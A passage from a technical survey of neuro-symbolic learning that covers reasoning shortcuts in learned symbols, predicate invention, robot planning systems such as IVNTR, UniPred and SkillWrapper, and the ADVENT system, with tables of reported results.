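The designers still made many of the decisions. They cut the input into one image per digit, listed the possible answers, and decided how many arguments each table has and which images lead to which table. For longer numbers, they also specified that there are two carry states and trained the system on single digits first. In terms of Kramer's questions, people decided when to invent symbols and how to use them, and training determined what the symbols mean. DSL also stores addition as a table of 100 separate facts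 and needs examples of each one, because it doesn't express addition as a clause with variables.

### Ten digits under other names

In one trained system, symbol 0 stood for the digit 4 and symbol 1 stood for 7. The cell for symbols 0 and 1 contained 11, which is correct. If we rename the symbols in any order π and move the cells of the table G to match, so that

G′[π(a), π(b)] = G[a, b]

then every answer stays the same. Ten symbols have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and the sums give no reason to prefer one of them. To read the table, Daniele and colleagues compared the symbols with labelled digits and chose the order that matched best. A person therefore needs some labels to name the symbols, although DSL doesn't need them to learn. This is the same freedom that let "inv" mean "parent".

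Renaming the symbols is harmless because the table changes with them. When people supply the rules, the table is fixed, so each symbol must have the meaning it has in those rules. The network may then learn a wrong mapping from images to symbols that still gives the right answers. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

In a small example, one network separately classifies two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The network can label the two digits in four ways. The table shows which of these labelings give correct answers for all four pairs of images when the fixed rule is XOR and when it is the sum.

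| Mapping | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | Fits XOR | Fits the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Swapped | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no |

Two mappings fit XOR, because swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs doesn't change whether they differ. Only the correct mapping fits the sum, since the swapped one would turn 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, which is 2.

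If the network instead sees both images at once, it can map each of the four pairs to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 mappings. For XOR, a mapping fits if it sends every pair to one with the same answer. Two pairs have answer 0 and two have answer 1, so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. For the sum, only (0,1) and (1,0) share an answer, so four mappings fit. More data would not help, because the training set already contains every possible pair.

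Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the general formula. It counts the mappings α for which

rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every combination of true symbols g in the training data

The correct mapping always fits, and every other mapping in the count is a shortcut.

The swapped mapping is a shortcut if XOR is a fixed rule, but if DSL had learned the table too, the mapping would only rename the symbols. This would be harmless because nothing else in DSL relies on symbol 1 meaning the digit 1, and a new table for addition could undo the swap. When the rules are learned, only mappings that lose information do harm.

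To see this, add the digit 2 and let the label be whether the sum of the two digits is odd. With the rule fixed, 6 of the 27 ways to map three digits to three symbols fit, and 5 of those are shortcuts. If the learner also chooses the nine cells of the table, 198 combinations of mapping and table fit. Only six of them are renamings. In the other 192, the digits 0 and 2 share a symbol, and no change of names can separate them again. (There are six ways to choose the two symbols in use, and the five unused cells can contain anything, which gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192.)

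*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls these *joint reasoning shortcuts*. On a slightly larger version of the task, it counts 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns the rule.

They also tested DSL itself, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. When DSL trained on sums, its symbols matched the digits with a score of 0.98. When it trained on whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.94 for its answers but only 0.07 for its symbols.

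We would expect the 0.07 if DSL used one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Even with the best matching, each symbol would match only one of its five digits. Two digits would then have an F1 score of 1/3 and the other eight would have zero, for an average of 0.07.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the symbols are for. "Even" and "odd" suit this task better than ten digits, and a deep network should discard irrelevant detail. But they are no use for subtraction, because no table can give the answer to 7 − 3 from "odd" and "odd". The network trained on sums could learn subtraction in a second because it still distinguished all ten digits.

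A wrong mapping can be dangerous when people reuse a network and trust the names of its symbols, as with a robot that plans using predicates learned from camera images. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights will always stop correctly. But if engineers put it in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are people in the road.

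### When answers are enough

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a system trained only on answers recovers the intended symbols and rules, up to renaming, if it fits the answers perfectly and four conditions hold. Each image must determine its true symbols, and those symbols must determine the answer. Splitting probability between two combinations of symbols with different answers must never make an answer more certain than committing to one combination would. Finally, the count of joint shortcuts must be zero. An equivalent theorem covers the case where the rules are fixed.

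Addition meets the last condition, which is the hardest. If 3 and 5 shared a symbol, 3 + 0 and 5 + 0 would lead to the same cell, and one of the answers would be wrong. The same is true of any two digits, so ten digits need ten symbols. The argument fails when the answer is only whether the sum is odd or even, because 3 and 5 then give the same answer whatever digit is added to them.

The argument also depends on which pairs are in the data. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a system with the correct rule for addition can misclassify the digits 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4 and still get both sums right.

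These theorems assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. For finite data, Marconato and colleagues report a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues about fixed rules and a single network that classifies every image separately. If the rule gives a different answer for each pair of identical symbols, the error on the symbols shrinks along with the error on the answers. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on are all different, but XOR doesn't, because both pairs give 0. With two images, the symbol error shrinks only as the square root of the answer error, because two mistakes can cancel out. If a network misclassifies a tenth of the images, both images in a pair will be wrong about one time in a hundred, so an answer error of 1% may come with a symbol error of around 10%.

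### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedy for shortcuts is to make the network classify each image separately. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on digit addition until each had produced 30 nearly perfect runs. Between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut when the network saw both images together, but none had when it classified them separately.

This isn't enough when the data are incomplete. In another experiment, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A system could swap even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. For example, 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. The table gives F1 scores for the digits as percentages. All three systems received the rule for addition and classified the images separately. Semantic Loss is the design that penalises broken rules,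 and Logic Tensor Networks use soft logic.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rebuild the image from the symbols | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Use all symbols equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for some digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, Semantic Loss scored 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits, so high accuracy on the task doesn't show that a system has learned the right symbols. No single remedy worked well for any system, and the best combination depended on the system. Rebuilding the image, as auto-encoders do, had no effect by itself. It can stop two digits from sharing a symbol, but not from swapping symbols.

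Training on several tasks at once was more effective. On a dataset with only three different pairs of digits, all three systems scored zero for the digits when they learned only sums, and between 38% and 78% when they learned only products. They scored at least 98% when they learned both, because few wrong mappings fit both rules. This suggests that a vocabulary is more likely to have its intended meaning if several tasks share it, though someone has to find tasks that do.

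On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4% for the car's actions and 39.4% for the concepts. Adding labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%.

Most of these remedies fail when systems must also learn the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues found that rebuilding images and using all symbols equally often, even in combination, did not improve the symbols or the rules on the odd-or-even task. Labels for the digits helped. Training on altered copies of each image stopped digits from merging, but the symbols still didn't match the digits.

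They also tried a biased version of the task with no pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. A network that learns "odd" and "even" and then subtracts the second from the first fits all the remaining pairs but fails on the missing ones. A system without extra labels scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing ones. Labels for every digit raised the score on the missing pairs to 0.40. It reached 0.97 only when the researchers also supervised the rules, which left the system little to discover.

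Recent work tries to reduce the number of labels. For example, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares images with a few labelled prototypes and reports very good results even on difficult tests. Its argument that this removes many shortcuts assumes that images of the same concept form clusters inside the network, which is likely for digits but less certain for concepts such as "obstacle".

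Another option is to check a task for shortcuts beforehand. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the rules as constraints and checks whether exactly one mapping satisfies them. Checking only swaps between two symbols can miss shortcuts. For example, suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, and the answer is the remainder when a − b is divided by 3. Swapping any two symbols changes some answers, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 changes none.

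If several meanings fit the data equally well, a system can at least be uncertain about them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) derives that the ideal response is to spread probability evenly over them. Systems that treat each concept as independent of the others can't do this, and instead settle on one meaning without evidence.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that how a system connects its rules to its network is critical. If the design affects which mapping training tends to find, while the rules and data determine which mappings fit, this conclusion can be reconciled with the view of Marconato and colleagues that a new architecture alone cannot prevent shortcuts. In the August 2026 version of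 their overview, Marconato and colleagues still list finding effective remedies that don't need expensive labels as an open problem.

### Inventing relations between objects

DSL's symbols describe single images, and it cannot build new symbols from them. In *Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2023) describe NeSy-π, a system that can build new symbols from existing ones. It starts with grounded predicates for the colour and shape of objects and for the distance and direction between them, and invents relations from these predicates.

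It learns from scenes that do or do not show some pattern, such as three identical objects. In each round, it extends its current clauses by one condition and gives every clause two scores between 0 and 1. *Necessity* is the average degree to which the clause holds in the positive scenes, and *sufficiency* is the average degree to which it fails in the negative ones. NeSy-π then joins high-scoring clauses under a new name:

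```
inv3(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X), color(O1,blue), color(O2,blue).
inv3(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X), color(O1,red), color(O2,red).
```

This predicate means that scene X contains two blue objects or two red ones. The next round can use it in longer clauses, so new predicates can build on earlier ones. A learner based on differentiable ILP then assembles the final rule.

NeSy-π scores clauses before naming them. This avoids a difficulty older learners had, where a definition explains nothing until another clause uses it. But each clause must then be informative about the target on its own, so NeSy-π would probably miss concepts like parity, whose parts don't predict the target separately.

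Sha and colleagues compared it with αILP, which uses the same kind of learner without invention. They tested both on eight patterns, each with 64 positive and 64 negative scenes.

| Pattern | αILP, accuracy | NeSy-π, accuracy | αILP, minutes | NeSy-π, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle (2D) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| Two pairs (2D) | 0.64 | 1.00 | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| Full house (2D) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
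| Check mark (2D) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 22.4 | 10.3 |
| Three same (3D) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Two pairs (3D) | 0.64 | 1.00 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Shape in shape (3D) | 0.79 | 1.00 | 14.7 | 3.2 |
| Check mark (3D) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 19.4 | 10.6 |

NeSy-π was more accurate and faster than αILP on every pattern. αILP did not receive the hand-written background knowledge that such systems normally use, so the comparison shows that invention is better than having no background knowledge, but not that it is as good as having an expert write it. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores are also partly due to the small number of colours, shapes and positions.

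Some of the invented predicates are clear, such as "these two objects have the same colour", but others are not. For example, one predicate in the 3D solution for two pairs holds if both objects are green, if both are pink, or if the first is a blue sphere, whatever the second is. It works only because other conditions in the final rule make up for its gaps. A later system, *EXPIL* (2024), extends this work to agents that discover concepts while learning to play games.

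The exception in the table, "full house", requires four objects that are all different. Nine kinds of object can make such a scene in 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways, and NeSy-π would have to cover them by joining clauses for particular colours and shapes. Sha and colleagues suggest instead learning the opposite, that two objects are the same, and negating it. NOPI's rule for "all the cones are red" has this form.

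## Inventing predicates for robot planning

Sha and colleagues judged an invented relation by whether it helped sort scenes into two groups. Robot planning is a stricter test, because a planner uses its predicates to predict what will be true after several actions. For each action it needs an *operator*, which lists the facts that must hold beforehand (the preconditions), the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. If the vocabulary lacks an important predicate, some plans will fail when the robot carries them out, or the planner will find no plan for a task the robot could do, and researchers can count both kinds of error.

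### One description for two states

Suppose a robot has to put a toy in a box, and its only predicates are "on_table" and "in_box", which apply to toys. The toy is on the table in two states, but the robot's gripper is empty in one and holds a towel in the other. The robot can pick up the toy only when its gripper is empty, but both states have the same description, on_table(toy), so no precondition built from these two predicates can separate them. The robot will either try to grab the toy with a full gripper, if the operator allows the pick, or never move the toy, if the operator forbids it.

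A predicate for an empty gripper solves the problem:

```
pick(T)
    needs:    on_table(T), gripper_empty
    deletes:  on_table(T), gripper_empty

put_down_towel
    needs:    not gripper_empty
    adds:     gripper_empty
```

From the state with the towel, the planner now puts the towel down before it picks up the toy. The new predicate has to appear both as a precondition of one action and as an effect of another. If no action could make "gripper_empty" true, a full gripper would be a dead end. (A complete model would also need a predicate for what the robot is holding, since the second operator as written would let it put down a towel it doesn't have.)

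### Scoring predicates by planning time

In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) searched for such predicates automatically. Their robot starts with numerical data, such as the positions of blocks, and a few predicates for stating goals, such as "block a is on block b". It plans at two levels. A symbolic planner finds a sequence of operators, and neural networks called samplers then propose the physical details, such as where to grip a block. If none of the proposed details work, the symbolic planner produces another sequence.

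Candidate predicates come from a small grammar. A predicate can compare one number with a threshold, negate another predicate, or say that something holds for all objects. The system lists the 200 simplest candidates. In each round, it tries adding each remaining candidate to the vocabulary and keeps the one that most improves a score. It stops when no candidate improves the score.

The ideal score would be the time that planning takes with the new vocabulary, but measuring it would mean training new samplers for every set of predicates. Silver and colleagues estimate it from demonstrations instead. The planner produces several symbolic plans for each training task, and the estimated probability that a plan works is

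(1 − ε) · ε^|length of the plan − length of the demonstration|, with ε = 0.00001

The reasoning is that demonstrators take nearly the shortest route. If a much shorter plan worked, the demonstrator would probably have used it.

In one of the paper's examples, block 4 sits on block 2, and the goal is a tower with block 1 on block 2 on block 3. Building the tower takes six actions if block 1 is free. The table shows the shortest symbolic plan as the vocabulary grows.

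| Vocabulary | Shortest symbolic plan | Estimated chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Goal predicates | 2 actions: stack the blocks without picking them up | 10⁻²⁰ |
| + "holding" | 4 actions: pick up block 2 from under block 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| + "nothing above" | 5 actions: pick up block 2 while still holding block 4 | 10⁻⁵ |
| + "hand empty" | 6 actions: put block 4 down first | almost 1 |

Each new predicate removes a group of impossible plans that the planner would otherwise try first. This lowers the estimated planning time even while other predicates are missing, so the system can add one predicate at a time.

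The system learned from 50 to 200 demonstrations in each of four simulated domains. It then had ten seconds to plan each test task, and these tasks had more objects and harder goals than the demonstrations.

| Domain | Goal predicates only | Invented predicates | Hand-designed predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 39.6% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Building towers | 3.2% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
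| Painting objects | 0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Using tools | 0% | 96.8% | 100% |

In the simplest domain, planning was also about seven times faster with the invented predicates than with the hand-designed ones. Besides equivalents of "held" and "hand empty", the system invented "this block is not on any target" and "this target is clear". The first stops the planner from moving blocks that are already in place, and the second stops it from putting a block on a target that another block needs.

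Silver and colleagues also tried choosing predicates by how well the operators predicted the next state, a common approach in earlier work. This method found good predicates but too few. In the tower domain, it could stop after choosing "holding", because the operators then made no wrong predictions on the demonstrations. The demonstrations contain no failed attempts to lift a second block, so nothing in them contradicts an operator that allows it. The planning score makes up for the missing failures by treating suspiciously short plans as evidence that more predicates are needed.

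### Training a predicate from its effects

A threshold on one number may be enough to define "the gripper is open", but not a predicate that depends on an object's shape. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the grammar with neural networks. Their system, IVNTR, learns a predicate from a guess about which actions change it, so nobody has to label the states in which, for example, the gripper is empty.

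The guess gives each action +1 if it makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it has no effect. For the predicate "the gripper is empty", "pick" gets −1, "place" gets +1 and "push" gets 0. For each pick in the demonstrations, the network should output 1 for the state before it and 0 for the state after it. For a push, the two outputs should be the same. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from meeting these requirements.

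A wrong guess often contradicts itself. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that looks at an object and then grasps it. If the guess is that both actions change the predicate from false to true, then the predicate must be true in the state between them, because that state follows the look, and also false, because it precedes the grasp. No network can satisfy both requirements, so the loss stays high.

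With M actions, there are 3^M − 1 possible guesses, excluding the one in which nothing changes. Ten actions give 59,048 guesses for each combination of argument types. IVNTR starts with guesses in which only one action matters. If the loss is high for an action that a guess treats as irrelevant, IVNTR prioritizes guesses in which that action matters too. It collects the networks with a low loss and uses the planning score of Silver and colleagues to select the final vocabulary from them.

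A low loss shows only that the network's output changes at the right moments. If the arm always rose when the gripper closed, the network could track the arm instead of the gripper, which would be a kind of reasoning shortcut.

Li and colleagues tested IVNTR in six simulated domains on tasks with more objects than in training. In two of the domains, for example, the training tasks had at most one movable platform to climb on, and the test tasks had two. IVNTR solved 77% of the test tasks on average, with rates from 53% to 93% depending on the domain. The other learners solved at most 35% in any domain. The grammar method solved none in five domains and could not handle the point clouds in the sixth.

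IVNTR needed 500 demonstrations per domain, and 2,000 for the two with platforms. In those two domains, the researchers also tested the learned predicates on a real four-legged robot with an arm. IVNTR scored 0.78 and 0.55, with up to three attempts per task, while planners that an expert built by hand scored 0.83 and 0.59.

IVNTR can do better with its own guesses about predicates' effects than with effects supplied by people. In a block-stacking domain, it solved 82% of the larger tasks with its own guesses and 63% when the researchers supplied the true effects of the hand-designed predicates.

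### A language model that proposes effects

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniPred, which trains predicates as IVNTR does but, like ADVENT, uses a language model to propose them. The language model receives the object types, the actions, the known predicates and some demonstrations. It then proposes new predicates and specifies which actions make each one true or false.

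UniPred trains a classifier to match each proposal and converts the classifier's loss on separate data into a score from 0 to 100. The language model receives its past proposals with their scores and suggests new effects. A low score means the proposed effects were probably inconsistent with the demonstrations. UniPred adds classifiers with a loss below about 0.005 to the pool and stops when the pool reaches a target size or after a maximum number of rounds. For camera images, the classifiers work on features from DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, so they need few examples.

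UniPred also changes how the final selection treats "for all" predicates, such as "no toys are on the table". Wiping the table needs this predicate as a precondition, or the robot will sweep the toys away. But no action has it as a fixed effect, because putting a toy in the box makes it true only if it was the last toy on the table. UniPred's operators therefore change only basic predicates, such as "this toy is on the table", and the planner works out the "for all" predicates from them after each step.

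The table compares UniPred with IVNTR on unseen simulated tasks.

| Domain | UniPred, success | IVNTR, success | UniPred, minutes to learn | IVNTR, minutes to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 | 85 |
| Blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 | 216 |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 196 | 753 |
| Packing | 100% | 0% | 61 | – |
| Table cleaning | 93.4% | 0% | 13 | – |

The zeros come from the selection step, not from the way IVNTR invents predicates. IVNTR solved 91.6% of the table-cleaning tasks when it used UniPred's selection method, and UniPred solved none when that method was removed. The difference on Blocks is also doubtful, since IVNTR scored 82.0% on that domain in its own paper. The language model's clear contribution is speed, and its queries cost about 15 cents on Satellites and 17 cents on Blocks.

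Most of that speed comes from the names of the actions. On average over three domains, learning took 95 minutes with UniPred and 351 with IVNTR. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of actions and known predicates from the prompt, UniPred took 310 minutes, losing about five-sixths of the time saved, though its success hardly changed. A language model can infer two useful predicates from a name like "PickToyFromTable".

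The numerical score matters less. When the language model received only the list of proposals UniPred had accepted, without the score, success stayed the same and learning took 16% longer. But when it had to complete the vocabulary in a single attempt instead of over repeated rounds, average success on unseen tasks fell from 94% to 25%.

### Letting a vision-language model label the states

*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), by Ashay Athalye and colleagues, presents Pix2Pred, a system that uses a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. The model proposes the predicates and judges whether each one holds in an image, so the system trains no classifiers. The paper reports that 3 to 12 demonstrations were enough to invent meaningful predicates and plan for new objects, longer tasks and new goals.

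Wang and colleagues tested Pix2Pred on photographs from two real tabletop domains, with 20 demonstrations in each. Without prompts carefully written for the domain, it did not propose key predicates such as "hand empty", and it labelled cluttered scenes inconsistently, so it got no score. The researchers then gave it a complete set of predicates and, in another version, some correct labels as well. The table shows how often each system produced a workable plan for the five unseen tasks in each domain.

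| System | Table cleaning | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| IVNTR with UniPred's selection | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Pix2Pred, given predicates and some labels | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| Pix2Pred, given predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |

The scored versions of Pix2Pred did not invent any predicates, so the comparison is mostly between ways of labelling images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whole systems and did not isolate predicate invention. Their version of Pix2Pred also used GPT-4o, already an old model by the end of 2025. A newer model might have done better at both proposing predicates and labelling images.

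In trials with a real arm, a task scored 1 if the robot succeeded on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. UniPred averaged 0.78 in table cleaning and 0.87 in retrieval. A person who chose each action for the same robot scored 0.87 and 0.95, so perception and movement errors explain part of UniPred's shortfall from a perfect score. Pix2Pred with both kinds of help scored 0.52 and 0.57.

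### Learning from failed actions

All these systems learn from demonstrations of successful plans, which don't include failures such as trying to pick something up with a full gripper. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) lets the robot make such mistakes. It starts without predicates, operators or demonstrations, but has a camera, a set of skills such as picking up and pouring, and a way to tell whether each attempt succeeded.

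In each round, GPT-5 proposes sequences of skills to try. SkillWrapper favours sequences in which its current operators predict a chosen mix of successes and failures, and sequences with pairs of skills that the robot has rarely tried in a row. After the robot has carried out a sequence, SkillWrapper looks for two kinds of contradiction:

- *Preconditions.* The same skill succeeded once and failed once, but the current operators predict success both times. The toy and the towel are an example.
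- *Effects.* A successful and a failed attempt change the symbolic description in the same way. Before there is a predicate for bread with peanut butter on it, for instance, spreading changes nothing in the description whether it works or not.

For each contradiction, GPT-5 compares images from the two attempts and proposes a predicate with a short definition. In one experiment it proposed "gripper_empty", defined as "the robot's gripper is visually not holding any object". The prompt forbids predicates such as "is graspable", because an image doesn't show whether they are true. Such a predicate would also nearly restate the outcome it should explain.

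GPT-5 then judges whether the new predicate holds in the recorded images, and SkillWrapper learns trial operators that can use it. SkillWrapper groups successful attempts by the changes they caused, and for each group it takes as preconditions the facts that held before every attempt. The predicate's score is the share of all recorded attempts, including failures, whose outcomes these operators predict correctly. SkillWrapper keeps the predicate if the score is above 60% in simulation or 50% on real robots.

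This filter is weak because SkillWrapper builds its operators to cover every successful attempt, except for small groups that it discards as noise. So if more than half of the attempts succeeded, even a useless predicate will usually score above 50%. Extra predicates can also do harm. Yang and colleagues found that an unnecessary predicate for "on the cutting board" split the data into groups so small that accidental facts remained as preconditions.

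### What SkillWrapper guarantees

Yang and colleagues want operators that are *sound*, meaning that every plan works as predicted, and *complete*, meaning that the planner finds a plan whenever the skills can reach the goal. They prove that a model has both properties if it is exactly right about when each skill succeeds and which states count as success. (For soundness, they leave out plans in which two operators for the same skill apply at once and predict different effects.)

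They also prove that once no contradictions remain, the model is consistent with every recorded success and failure, even if GPT-5 mislabels some images. But this result follows almost directly from the stopping rule, and it assumes that GPT-5 eventually proposes a predicate to resolve each contradiction.

The strongest theorem concerns attempts that the robot has not yet made. It says that the model's average error on the kind of data the robot collects approaches zero as the number of episodes grows. This requires GPT-5's labels to be correct. The framework also assumes that skills have predictable outcomes and that the robot can observe everything relevant. In its simplest form, the bound on the probability that the error is still above ε after K episodes is

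|H| · e^(−Kε)

where |H| is the number of models the system could learn. Yang and colleagues' upper limit for this number is enormous. One tabletop experiment had five objects and six learned predicates with at most two arguments. The limit then allows 3^(6 × 5²) = 3¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁷¹, operators for each skill, and the bound becomes useful only after more than 10⁷¹ episodes. The theorem describes what happens in the long run, and the case for SkillWrapper after a few dozen attempts has to come from experiments.

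### Kitchens and real grippers

In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper had five rounds of 15 actions to learn to make burgers. The researchers then gave it 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and ten impossible ones, for which the right answer was that no plan exists.

| Source of the predicates | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, who also wrote the operators | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
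| The simulator | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-5, in batches from all the images | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| None (a model chooses each action directly) | 46% | 14% | 20% |

The version that proposes predicates in batches is the closest equivalent of Pix2Pred in this setting. It kept adding unnecessary predicates, and its operators had so many preconditions that they ruled out most valid plans.

The simulator's eight predicates describe every possible state without ambiguity, yet they led to many plans that could not work. None of them meant "nothing is on top of this object", so the planner produced plans to take food from the bottom of a stack. This condition can be derived from the eight predicates by checking that no other object is stacked on the object. But the operators could use only the listed predicates as preconditions, so the missing one was necessary in Cropper and Morel's sense.

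On a real tabletop arm, SkillWrapper learned in three small environments, with one round of 15 actions in each. It solved 77% of new problems, compared with 67% for the expert's operators. Yang and colleagues then moved the learned model to a larger environment with all five objects, where it needed an average of four plans per problem, compared with 5.3 for the expert's operators. Each set had only five problems, so these differences may not mean much. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may apply its own definitions to images more easily than an expert's.

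Labelling was the main weakness. GPT-5 labelled four of the six tabletop predicates correctly every time, but "gripper_empty" and "holding" only 60% of the time, and these two caused all the planning failures. The mistakes involved a sponge whose colour was probably too close to the background's. SkillWrapper therefore could not reliably use a predicate even when it had invented the right one. UniPred's trained classifiers are one remedy, though they also did poorly on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds until Wang and colleagues trained them on altered copies of the demonstrations. With 20 times as much data from such copies, accuracy reached 88% for "hand empty" and 97% for "in the box".

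### What people still provide

In every one of these experiments, people chose the skills and the types of object each skill applies to. The systems differ in what else they receive:

| System | Predicates provided | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Goals | 50–200 demonstrations |
| IVNTR | Goals and fixed properties | 500–2,000 demonstrations |
| UniPred | Goals and fixed properties | 50–500 simulated or 20 real demonstrations |
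| Pix2Pred | Goals | 3–12 demonstrations |
| SkillWrapper | None | 45–75 attempted actions |

The systems were tested in different domains, so the amounts of data they used can't be used to rank them. The source of the data matters more. In the simulated experiments by Silver, Li and Wang and their colleagues, planners with hand-designed predicates produced the demonstrations. This is reasonable for a controlled test, but it doesn't show that the systems save people the work of designing predicates for each domain. The 20 real demonstrations for UniPred are more convincing because a person controlled the arm directly, although people also had to divide the videos into separate actions.

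Yang and colleagues compare SkillWrapper with eight other methods, including VisualPredicator, which writes its predicates as Python code, and a 2026 method by Liang and colleagues. These two methods start with some predicates, partly specified operators and training tasks, and neither has been tested on a real robot.

The choice of skills also determines which predicates are worth inventing. A predicate for whether the gripper is empty is useful because picking things up is a skill that can fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of UniPred's predicates depends on the skills it is given, and each skill must have one fixed set of effects on the basic predicates. SkillWrapper can learn several operators for one skill but, like UniPred, it can't discover new skills.

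With those skills, the invented predicates transfer to tasks with more objects, but they rarely build on one another. Apart from negations and "for all" versions, each predicate comes directly from the numbers or images. SkillWrapper's vocabularies had six to twelve predicates, all on one level.

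## Language models that propose predicates and program libraries

In robot planning, UniPred and SkillWrapper use language models to propose predicates, and a planner or a failed action shows which proposals are useful. The same approach could help with predicate invention, a long-standing difficulty in inductive logic programming. Metagol needs templates for its invented predicates, and POPPI searches through possible definitions one by one. A language model can instead write a complete definition from a few examples, with a readable name. Other researchers use language models to build libraries of functions or proved results, in the hope that work on early tasks will make later ones easier.

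### Proposals that Prolog can run

*ADVENT* (July 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with the rule learner Aleph and Prolog, the standard language for running logic programs.

ADVENT first checks whether the current vocabulary is adequate. It samples a tenth of the examples, picks 1% of the positive ones in that sample, and has Aleph search for a rule starting from each. With 10,000 positive examples, that makes ten attempts. During this check Aleph may use only variables, so it can find "two cards have the same suit" but not "one card is a heart". If every attempt ends with Aleph restating its starting example as a fact, ADVENT treats the vocabulary as inadequate and calls the language model. This is a quick but rough way to answer Kramer's question of when to invent a symbol. The vocabulary passes if a single rule covers one other example, so it may pass even when it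 can express only part of the concept.

The language model receives the existing predicates, five positive and two negative examples, and every predicate saved from earlier tasks. It writes new predicates in Prolog and specifies their arguments. Prolog tries to load each definition and returns an error message if it can't. If the definition loads, Prolog runs it on a sample of examples, and the model receives the results for positive and negative examples side by side. The model has at most three rounds. ADVENT then repeats the vocabulary check, and Aleph learns the final rule.

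In one run, the task was to recognise a pair in poker. The model first proposed "two cards have the same suit", but Prolog's output showed that this also held for negative examples. The model then wrote a predicate that lists each card's suit and rank. The repeated rank was easy to see in the output for the positive examples.

If an invented predicate contributes to a successful rule, ADVENT saves both in a pool for later tasks.

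### Poker hands disguised as trains

The researchers tested ADVENT on nine types of poker hand, from one pair up to royal flush. To keep the models from recalling the rules of poker, they turned each hand into a train, each card into a car, each suit into a shape and each rank into a load number. Finding what distinguishes two groups of trains is a classic ILP exercise. Each of seven language models tried to learn each type of hand five times, for 45 trials per model in each setting. A trial succeeded only if the system learned the correct rule.

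| Setting | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, cards in any order | 0 of 9 concepts |
| Aleph alone, cards in fixed positions | 6 of 9 concepts |
| Language model and Aleph, unchecked proposals | 58% of trials |
| The same, model criticises its own proposals | 73% |
| The same, Prolog runs the proposals (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without the pool | 67% |

Executing the proposals helped most for models whose unchecked proposals were poor. It raised MiMo-V2-Omni's score from 31% to 93% and DeepSeek-R1's from 51% to 87%. Self-criticism was less reliable and lowered QwQ-32B's score from 62% to 49%. But on average, execution beat self-criticism by only seven points, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

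The effect of the pool depends on the concept. ADVENT learned the concepts in the order the table lists them, and each percentage comes from 35 trials.

| Concept | With pool | Without pool |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 63% | 57% |
| Two pairs | 71% | 69% |
| Three of a kind | 91% | 71% |
| Straight | 69% | 60% |
| Flush | 91% | 100% |
| Full house | 89% | 66% |
| Four of a kind | 91% | 83% |
| Straight flush | 94% | 63% |
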